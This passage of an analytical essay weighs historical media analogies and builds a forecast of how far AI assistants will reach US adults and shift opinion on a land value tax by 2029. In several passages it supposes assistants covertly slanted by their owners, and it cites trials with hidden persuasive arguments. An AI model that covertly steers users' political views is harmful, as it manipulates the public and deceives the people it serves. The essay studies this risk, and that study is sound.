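Burn-Murdoch groups the printing press with TikTok as media that widened the range of voices. Much of the support for this comes from the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Scribes had struggled just to preserve old texts, but print let scholars compare many of them side by side. "Contradictions became more visible; divergent traditions more difficult to reconcile," Eisenstein wrote. Print also increased the number of books. The Argument cites estimates of 2.7 million books produced in Western Europe in the 1300s and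 12.5 million printed between 1454 and 1500.

Other historians stress the opposite effect. James Simpson argues that print allowed tighter central surveillance of writing and sped up the formation of a common language, as London's English displaced other varieties. *From Arse to Elbow* adds that early presses were expensive and soon came under state control, in England through a London guild with a monopoly. Publishing a book in 1500 was as far out of reach for an ordinary person as starting a television network was in 1965.

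In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), Adrian Johns made a more basic criticism of Eisenstein, who had treated print as a technology that fixed texts and made them reliable. Johns showed that early printed books were full of errors and often pirated, and that readers learned to trust them only after printers, booksellers and authors spent generations building rules and reputations. On this view, the press had no effects of its own that a forecaster could transfer to AI.

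Eisenstein and Simpson may both be right, since Europe's Christians divided over religion while people in England came to write more alike. A claim that print made people converge or diverge is incomplete unless it specifies which people and in what respect.

### Making an analogy precise

To avoid such loose comparisons, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) propose in *AI is (not) the new* that anyone making an analogy name three things: the activity the technology affects, the principle by which it organizes that activity, and the mechanism that carries out the principle. Naming the activity matters because one technology can have several unrelated effects. The telegraph, for example, brought short factual dispatches to newspapers and a new kind of speculation to commodity markets.

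The next step is to separate consequences built into the mechanism from those that depend on people's choices. Qadri and colleagues treat identical copies as built into printing, but the division of the Church as dependent on choices, because the Reformation also needed translators and friendly princes. The table applies the method to the three older technologies they discuss, to broadcasting, and to AI assistants.

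| Technology | Activity | Principle | Mechanism | Built in | Depends on choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Copying texts | Make every copy alike | Movable type | Many similar copies | Who may print, and what |
| Library index | Finding information | Point to where it is | Page or shelf numbers | Readers must go to the source | What the indexer lists |
| Encyclopedia | Summarizing a subject | Editors judge what matters | Commissioned articles | Much is left out | Whether authors sign |
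| Broadcasting | Spreading news and entertainment | One programme for all | Transmitters | Everyone tuned in hears the same words | How many stations, and who runs them |
| AI assistant | Finding and summarizing together | Give a likely answer | Predicting text from patterns in training data | A newly composed answer | Whether it searches, cites and remembers the user |

Even the first row is debatable. Printers often corrected pages partway through a run and bound old and new sheets together, so copies of one edition could differ. Producing near-identical copies required careful work as well as a press.

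The broadcasting row shows a gap in the case for convergence. Viewers in the 1960s saw much the same news because there were few stations and because everyone watching a station saw the same thing. Only the first reason carries over to AI assistants, since a few companies provide them but each user can get different answers. Even the number of stations depended partly on choices. A commenter on Language Log notes that cheap programming let American radio stations serve minority tastes, while in Britain only the BBC could legally run a station until the 1970s. The equipment was much the same in both countries. A forecaster who predicts convergence from the small number of AI companies has to assume that they will keep giving similar answers to different people.

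Analogies can also come from outside the media. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares AI models to markets and elections, because a price or an election result also reduces what many people know or want to a simple, incomplete summary. A forecaster using this comparison would ask whose knowledge the summary leaves out, rather than who controls the channel.

### Whether lost sources are built in

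Qadri and colleagues argue that the way AI models work erases provenance, the record of where a claim came from. Unlike an index, which points to a source, a model breaks its training text into fragments and blends their patterns before it writes anything. A sentence from a scientific paper and one from a chat forum can come out in the same confident prose. Qadri and colleagues argue that searching the web before answering reduces this loss but doesn't eliminate it, because the user still reads a reworded answer.

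The claim is convincing for a model that answers from training alone, but weaker for assistants that search and cite. A newspaper reporter also rewords sources, and readers can still trace a claim if the article names them. Rewording prevents this only if the citation is missing or doesn't support the sentence. Most answers in the European Broadcasting Union's test had no serious sourcing fault. Few people click the links, but that reflects how people use assistants, not whether the claims can be traced.

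Qadri and colleagues partly concede the point. They recommend systems that can write only from retrieved documents, or that just query and summarize a fixed database. If such systems can preserve the trail back to sources, its loss depends on how companies build their products. The paper calls the line between consequences built into the technology and design choices contestable. Even training data may be partly traceable, since the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay says that someone with the right access to the model and its training text can link an output to individual sources. Ordinary users don't have that access, though companies could provide some of it.

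An audit could help settle the matter by asking assistants the same questions each year and measuring the share of cited pages that support the sentences attached to them. If that share rises towards 100% as products improve, the loss was mostly a choice. If it stays well below 100% however companies redesign their assistants, Qadri and colleagues are probably right.

### Comparing the features

| Medium | Suppliers | Two-way talk | Personalization | Visible source | Change after launch |
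|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed books | Many, often licensed | No | No | Usually author or printer | New editions |
| Library index | One per library | No | No | Yes | New entries |
| Encyclopedia | A few publishers | No | No | Editors, sometimes authors | New editions, often years apart |
| Telephone | One dominant US company | Yes, with a person | Complete | The caller | Slow |
| Broadcasting | A few networks | Rarely | No | Station and speaker | New programmes daily, new equipment slowly |
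| Social media | A few companies, millions of authors | Yes, with people | High | The account that posted | Ranking can change at any time |
| AI assistants | A few companies | Yes, with software | Some, growing with memory | Links if it searches | New instructions within days, new models within months |

Each difference makes particular historical findings less applicable to AI assistants. For example, the finding that partisan American newspapers did not measurably change votes is weak reassurance about a slanted AI assistant. If there were few suppliers and the instruction causing the slant were hidden, users could not switch assistants or allow for the bias as easily as newspaper readers could.

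The persuasion rates for German radio and Fox News are harder to apply to AI assistants because assistants hold conversations, which Hackenburg and colleagues found more persuasive than a written message. But people using an assistant usually choose the subject, whereas broadcasters chose it for their audiences. The older rates could be too low for arguments people ask for and too high for those they don't.

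Early television moved members of Congress towards the centre, an effect that probably depended on voters watching the same few channels. This is weaker evidence about AI assistants because they can personalize their answers. The small differences between people's Google results in 2013 are also limited evidence, because an assistant can rewrite the answer itself for each user.

Rapid change in a medium is a problem for any before-and-after study. Williams's team could compare Notel in 1973 and 1975 because television was much the same in both years. An assistant's maker might replace the model several times in two years, so the estimate would mix the effects of several products. Rapid change also makes the German radio study more useful, because it measured the effect of a change in who controlled the message.

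## A worked forecast from the combined evidence

No earlier medium is similar enough to AI assistants for its history to serve directly as a forecast. Forecasters have two methods for using partly similar past cases, and researchers have tested both.

### Reference classes and structured analogies

Reference class forecasting is a formal way of taking a starting estimate from past cases. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) illustrates it with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Then one of them asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

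Flyvbjerg divides the method into three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of past cases, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and decides where the new case belongs in it.

The best evidence that this method helps comes from British public works, where the government made it compulsory for large projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) reports that the average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Part of that fall comes simply from setting larger budgets. A project that costs £138 million overruns a budget of £100 million by 38%, but a budget of £131 million by only 5%. Planners who added 31% to every budget would have done as well on this measure without learning which projects were likely to go wrong. The method therefore seems good at removing a shared bias, but less is known about whether it helps with individual cases.

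Flyvbjerg adds that a suitable reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and that past cases can't reveal an outcome more extreme than any so far. Both limits apply to AI assistants.

A forecaster with only a few past cases can rate each one for similarity to the new case. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, recommend recruiting at least five experts. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, rates their similarity to the new one from 0 to 10, and notes the outcome each implies. An administrator then applies a rule chosen in advance, such as taking the outcome implied by the highest-rated case.

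Listing several cases helps a forecaster avoid settling for the first convenient one. When American officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine, they relied on the safety of a single British port, Milford Haven. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover. Experts using their own judgement picked the right outcome 32% of the time, barely better than the 28% expected from chance. Structured analogies were right 46% of the time, and 60% of the time when an expert could think of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one. The 60% comes from only 23 forecasts, and people who can recall two similar conflicts may forecast better by any method. More convincing evidence comes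 from 22 cases in which experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while applying the rule to their analogies would have been right 45% of the time.

Later tests of structured analogies found less benefit. *Forecasting effectiveness of policy implementation strategies* (Savio and Nikolopoulos, 2009) found no significant difference from unaided judgement, though its sample was small and the participants had moderate expertise. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) asked experts to predict the results of two government schemes, one of which subsidized laptops for students. A simplified version of structured analogies improved accuracy by 8.4%, but the experts made the final forecasts themselves, so the test left out the rule that had helped in the original study. Group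 discussion improved accuracy by 54.4%, but that figure comes from a single dinner meeting of five people.

On this evidence, structured analogies are worth using as a check on a forecast made in another way.

### Two questions about December 2029

The forecast has two parts. The first is an estimate of the share of US adults who will use an AI assistant at least weekly to find out about public affairs, meaning politics, government and issues such as housing. Reading an AI summary above search results counts as use.

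To settle the forecast, a survey organization with a randomly recruited panel would ask at least 1,000 adults in December 2029: "In the past seven days, did you use an AI chatbot, or read an AI-written answer in a search engine, to find out about politics, government or a public issue?" Fixing the wording now matters because small changes to a questionnaire have moved estimates of AI use by several percentage points. The answers will still contain errors. In February 2026, 10% of adults told Pew Research Center they weren't sure whether they ever read AI search summaries.

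If nobody runs that survey, Pew's series on chatbots and news could settle a narrower version of the forecast. In August 2026, 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Haner, and the author's middle forecast for August 2029 is 30%.

The second part concerns a land value tax, which applies to the value of a plot but not the building on it. Few Americans know much about this tax. Suppose the most popular assistants all favour it in their answers throughout 2029. How much higher would public support for it be that December than if the answers had been even-handed?

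An opinion poll couldn't settle this. To detect a change of 0.2 percentage points reliably, researchers would have to survey about a million people before and a million after, and they still wouldn't know what caused it. They would have to measure the parts separately:

- An audit would put the same questions to the assistants every month. If fewer than two-thirds of the answers favoured the tax, the forecast would lapse.
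- A survey and donated conversations would show how many people met such an answer.
- A randomized trial would give some users a leaning assistant and others an even-handed one, then compare their opinions in December.

Multiplying the results would give the figure to set beside the forecast. It would leave out people who hear the argument second-hand.

### Choosing the inputs

The forecast multiplies reach, exposure and effect per exposed person. All values below are the author's assumptions. Each range is meant to leave a one-in-ten chance that the true value is below the low end and a one-in-ten chance that it is above the high end.

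**The forecast uses a reach of 35%, 45% or 55% of adults.** Surveys that ask only about chatbots suggest a low starting point. Besides Pew's 15%, Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) found that 19% get news from them at least sometimes. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) implies that 44% use chatbots to learn about politics. But it asked people why they did this, and those who never did had to pick that answer from the list of reasons, so 44% is probably too high.

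Search summaries add many more people. According to Plainspoke, Pew found that 59% of adults see them often, up from 45% a year earlier. Reed reports that about 70% get news from search engines at least sometimes. If the two habits were unrelated, 0.59 × 0.70, or 41% of adults, would have both. But many of these people won't read a summary about public affairs every week, and the Reuters Institute notes that in early 2026 Google withheld summaries from some searches for breaking news. The current figure is perhaps 30%.

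The middle value of 45% is based on assumed growth of about 4.5 points a year, much of it among older people. Only 33% of adults over 64 see summaries often, compared with 76% of those under 30. The low value applies if growth soon stalls, as chatbot use for news did in the Reuters Institute's American data. The high value applies if Google extends summaries to most breaking news.

**The low, middle and high estimates of exposure are 2%, 10% and 40% of those users during the year.** Van Green found that 8% of adults, or about 16% of chatbot users, were using chatbots for information about the midterms in October 2026, when the campaign was in the news every day. Far fewer would ask about a land value tax, but the middle estimate reflects that it could come up over a year in answers about rents or local budgets. The low estimate assumes that people encounter it only when they ask about it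 by name. The high estimate assumes that assistants bring it up themselves, as in the trial by Velez and colleagues, where 60% of participants encountered the hidden argument within eight weeks.

**The low, middle and high estimates of the effect per exposed person are 0.03, 0.10 and 0.30 standard deviations.** Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.068 per person for brief, unrequested arguments and 0.36 immediately after an openly persuasive conversation. Someone who asks about the tax will read the answer more attentively than a passing remark. But most people will have asked months before December, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that only about 40% of an effect remained after one month. That would reduce 0.36 to about 0.14, and an answer that leans to one side should have less effect than an open argument, so the middle estimate is 0.10. The low estimate is about half the effect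 of the brief arguments, to allow for fading. The high estimate assumes that people encounter the same lean too often to forget it.

### Multiplying them

With the middle values, the calculation is:

0.45 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0045 standard deviations

If opinions follow a bell curve and the public is evenly divided, a small shift in opinion changes support by about 40 percentage points per standard deviation. A shift of 0.0045 standard deviations therefore changes support by about 0.18 points, or one adult in 550.

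The table shows the result when one input changes and the other two stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Points of support, low value | Points of support, high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 35% | 45% | 55% | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Exposure | 2% | 10% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Effect per exposed person | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

Exposure matters most, followed by the effect per person. Reach, which has by far the best data, matters least.

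Multiplying the three high values gives 2.6 points, but if the inputs are independent there is only one chance in a thousand that all three will be that high. A fairer way to combine them is to measure how many times larger each high value is than its middle value, which is 1.22, 4 and 3 times, and add the logarithms of these ratios as independent errors:

exp(√(ln² 1.22 + ln² 4 + ln² 3)) ≈ 5.9

The top of the range is then 0.18 × 5.9, or about 1.1 points. The same calculation with the low values gives a ratio of 7.6 and puts the bottom of the range at about 0.02 points.

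The inputs are probably not independent. An assistant reaches high exposure by raising the subject unasked, and people are less moved by arguments they didn't ask for. That makes the top of the range a little less likely than the formula implies.

Structured analogies give a second estimate. The author rates the trial by Velez and colleagues as the closest past case, at 7 out of 10, followed by Fox News at 4 and by German radio in 1933 and partisan American newspapers at 3 each. Under Green and Armstrong's rule, the forecast is therefore based on the trial. The trial moved support by about one point among people who all had the assistant, so with a reach of 45% the shift would be roughly half a point. This is more than double the first estimate but within its range. It is higher mostly because Velez and colleagues worked hard to get their argument in front of people. One author's ratings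 are a poor substitute for those of five experts.

### What the earlier cases lack

Unlike a television, an AI assistant keeps improving after people have adopted it, which could make them use it more and trust it more. To allow for this, the author raises the high value for reach from 55% to 60% and the middle value for effect from 0.10 to 0.12. The central estimate becomes:

0.45 × 0.10 × 0.12 × 40 ≈ 0.22 points

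The adjustment is small because improvement could also have the opposite effect. A better assistant might explain the case against the tax more fully, and users might become warier, as participants did in experiments when researchers warned them beforehand.

The owner's power to change the answers overnight needs separate treatment, because it could make most of the inputs out of date. If a company told its assistant to mention the tax whenever money came up, it would reach users who never ask about public affairs. In February 2026, 44% of US adults used ChatGPT, 24% used Gemini and 8% used Grok, according to Pew Research Center. If the instruction worked as well as it did for Velez and colleagues, whose participants moved by 0.034 standard deviations on average, the shifts would be:

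ChatGPT: 0.44 × 0.034 × 40 ≈ 0.6 points

Grok: 0.08 × 0.034 × 40 ≈ 0.1 points

These figures count anyone who ever uses the product, so they are somewhat too high. Both are within the range already given, but the owner could produce such a shift in about eight weeks and time it for a close vote. A forecaster relying on yearly surveys would probably miss the shift.

### Widening the range

Past predictions about new media went wrong in several typical ways, and each suggests a change to the forecast.

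People often predicted a device correctly but were wrong about how it would be used. Assistants could become mainly a way to get tasks done, with public affairs a minor use, or something people listen to every morning, like a radio bulletin. Other predictions were right about the direction but wrong about the date. In the middle forecast, reach grows by 4.5 percentage points a year, so a forecast that is two years early or late would be off by nine points. Widening the range of 35% to 60% by nine points at each end gives 26% to 69%, which rounds to 25% to 70%.

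Predictions that a new medium would bring peace, democracy or ruin mostly overstated its effect on people's minds. The low end of the forecast range for opinion change should therefore stay close to zero, however dramatic the technology seems.

Forecasters, Kahn and Wiener among them, were also too sure of themselves. Suppose that a range the author believes has an 80% chance of being right really has a 60% chance. On a bell curve, it would have to be about one and a half times as wide to reach 80%. For ratios, this means raising them to the power of 1.5, so 5.9 becomes about 14 and 7.6 becomes about 21. The final forecast is:

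| Question | Middle | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Adults using AI assistants weekly for public affairs, December 2029 | 45% | 25% to 70% |
| Added support for a land value tax if assistants favour it all year | 0.2 points | 0.01 to 3 points |

The second range is almost too wide to be useful to someone planning a campaign. It still rules out much, including the claim that a slant in assistants' ordinary answers would probably change the minds of a tenth of the public on one policy within a year.

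### Early signs

Some of these uncertainties should shrink before 2029. Trust is worth watching because the Reuters Institute found that people use chatbots more in countries where they trust them more for news. This link is closer than the one for social media. Using chatbots may also build trust, so the link doesn't show which comes first. Trust is low in the United States, where AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 9% of adults were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable.

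The thresholds and adjustments in this table are the author's.

| Sign | Latest figure | Threshold | Change to the middle forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% in August 2026 | 25% or more by August 2027, or 16% or less | Reach becomes 55%, or 35% |
| Google's AI summaries for breaking news | Often withheld in early 2026 | Shown for half of 100 leading news searches | Reach rises by 10 points |
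| Adults very confident that AI information is reliable | 9% in August 2026 | 20% | Effect rises from 0.12 to 0.15 |
| Assistants raising public issues unasked | No regular measurement | A fifth of users get a news digest by default | Exposure doubles to 20% |
| Trials of ordinary use lasting a month or more | 0.068 per exposed person for brief arguments | Above 0.20 or below 0.03 for answers people asked for | The trial's figure replaces 0.12 |

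Another six-point rise like the past year's would give 21% in August 2027, so reaching the first sign's 25% would mean that growth had sped up. The fourth sign, which nobody regularly measures, would change the opinion forecast more than the first three, because doubling exposure doubles the result.

### Scoring this and other forecasts

To earn a score, a forecast needs a probability, a date and a test. The most common score is the one that the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

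Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The worked forecast gives an 80% chance that reach will be between 25% and 70%. If the survey finds 52%, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it finds 18%, the score is (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each.

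A single score says little, because a good forecaster can be unlucky. Over many forecasts the score penalizes overconfidence. If the author's 80% ranges turned out to be right only 60% of the time, the average would be:

0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28

That is worse than answering "50%" to everything.

Few current forecasts about AI and belief are precise enough to receive a Brier score. The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University asked hundreds of experts how people might embrace, resist or struggle with AI, and its *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience* collects 15 of the replies. The analyst Daniel Rasmus writes that AI is becoming "a default source of truth" without anyone having agreed to it. Rosalie Day, who co-founded a company serving clinical research, expects most people to meet AI's growing role with "a despondent shrug". The futurist Jamais Cascio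 thinks AI will probably weaken people's ability to cope with change over the next few decades, but says a public backlash could prevent this.

The essays suggest a higher reach than 45%, and much deeper dependence than a 0.2-point shift in opinion on one tax would imply. But they don't contradict the worked forecast, since people could depend on assistants for hundreds of decisions without changing their views much on any one policy. None of these three predictions has a probability or a test, though it would be unfair to fault the writers for this, because the centre had asked for advice on resilience. Rasmus's claim could become a forecast if someone gave a probability that 20% of Americans will call AI their main source of news by December 2029. In the Reuters Institute's international survey of 2026, the figure was 1%.

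People's own plans are easier to check. In a May 2026 poll reported in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. Van Green's 8% in October suggests that about half of them didn't follow through, although that survey covered all adults and its question was only about the elections. The poll included no probability either, so it can't have a Brier score. Still, a forecaster who used stated plans to predict reach should have lowered the figure.

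*The good, the bad and the ugly*, by the research group Forethought, makes a more ambitious prediction, that it is "decently likely" people's grasp of the truth will become much better or much worse than in the past. It argues that AI's effects on how people work out what is true could reinforce themselves. Good reasoning tools help people recognize and build other good tools, while bad ones make it harder to notice the problem. AI models also learn from text that earlier models wrote, so errors can return in later versions. The paper accepts that people limit these effects when they adapt to deception and stop trusting sources that mislead them, but it expects AI to change faster than people can adapt.

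This can't be scored as it stands, because it gives no date and no measure of "much better". It does identify something that the worked forecast leaves out by stopping after one year. Suppose a lean adds 0.2 points of support each year, and let r be the proportion of the accumulated shift that survives into the next year. If r is 0.4, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found after a month, the total never passes:

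0.2 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.33 points

If the shift instead reinforces itself, with r at 1.2, it reaches about 1.5 points after five years and 5.2 after ten. Forethought's argument, applied to opinions, implies that r could be above 1. Nobody has measured r over a year for any AI assistant. Researchers could do so by surveying the participants in a persuasion trial again after twelve months of using assistants as usual.
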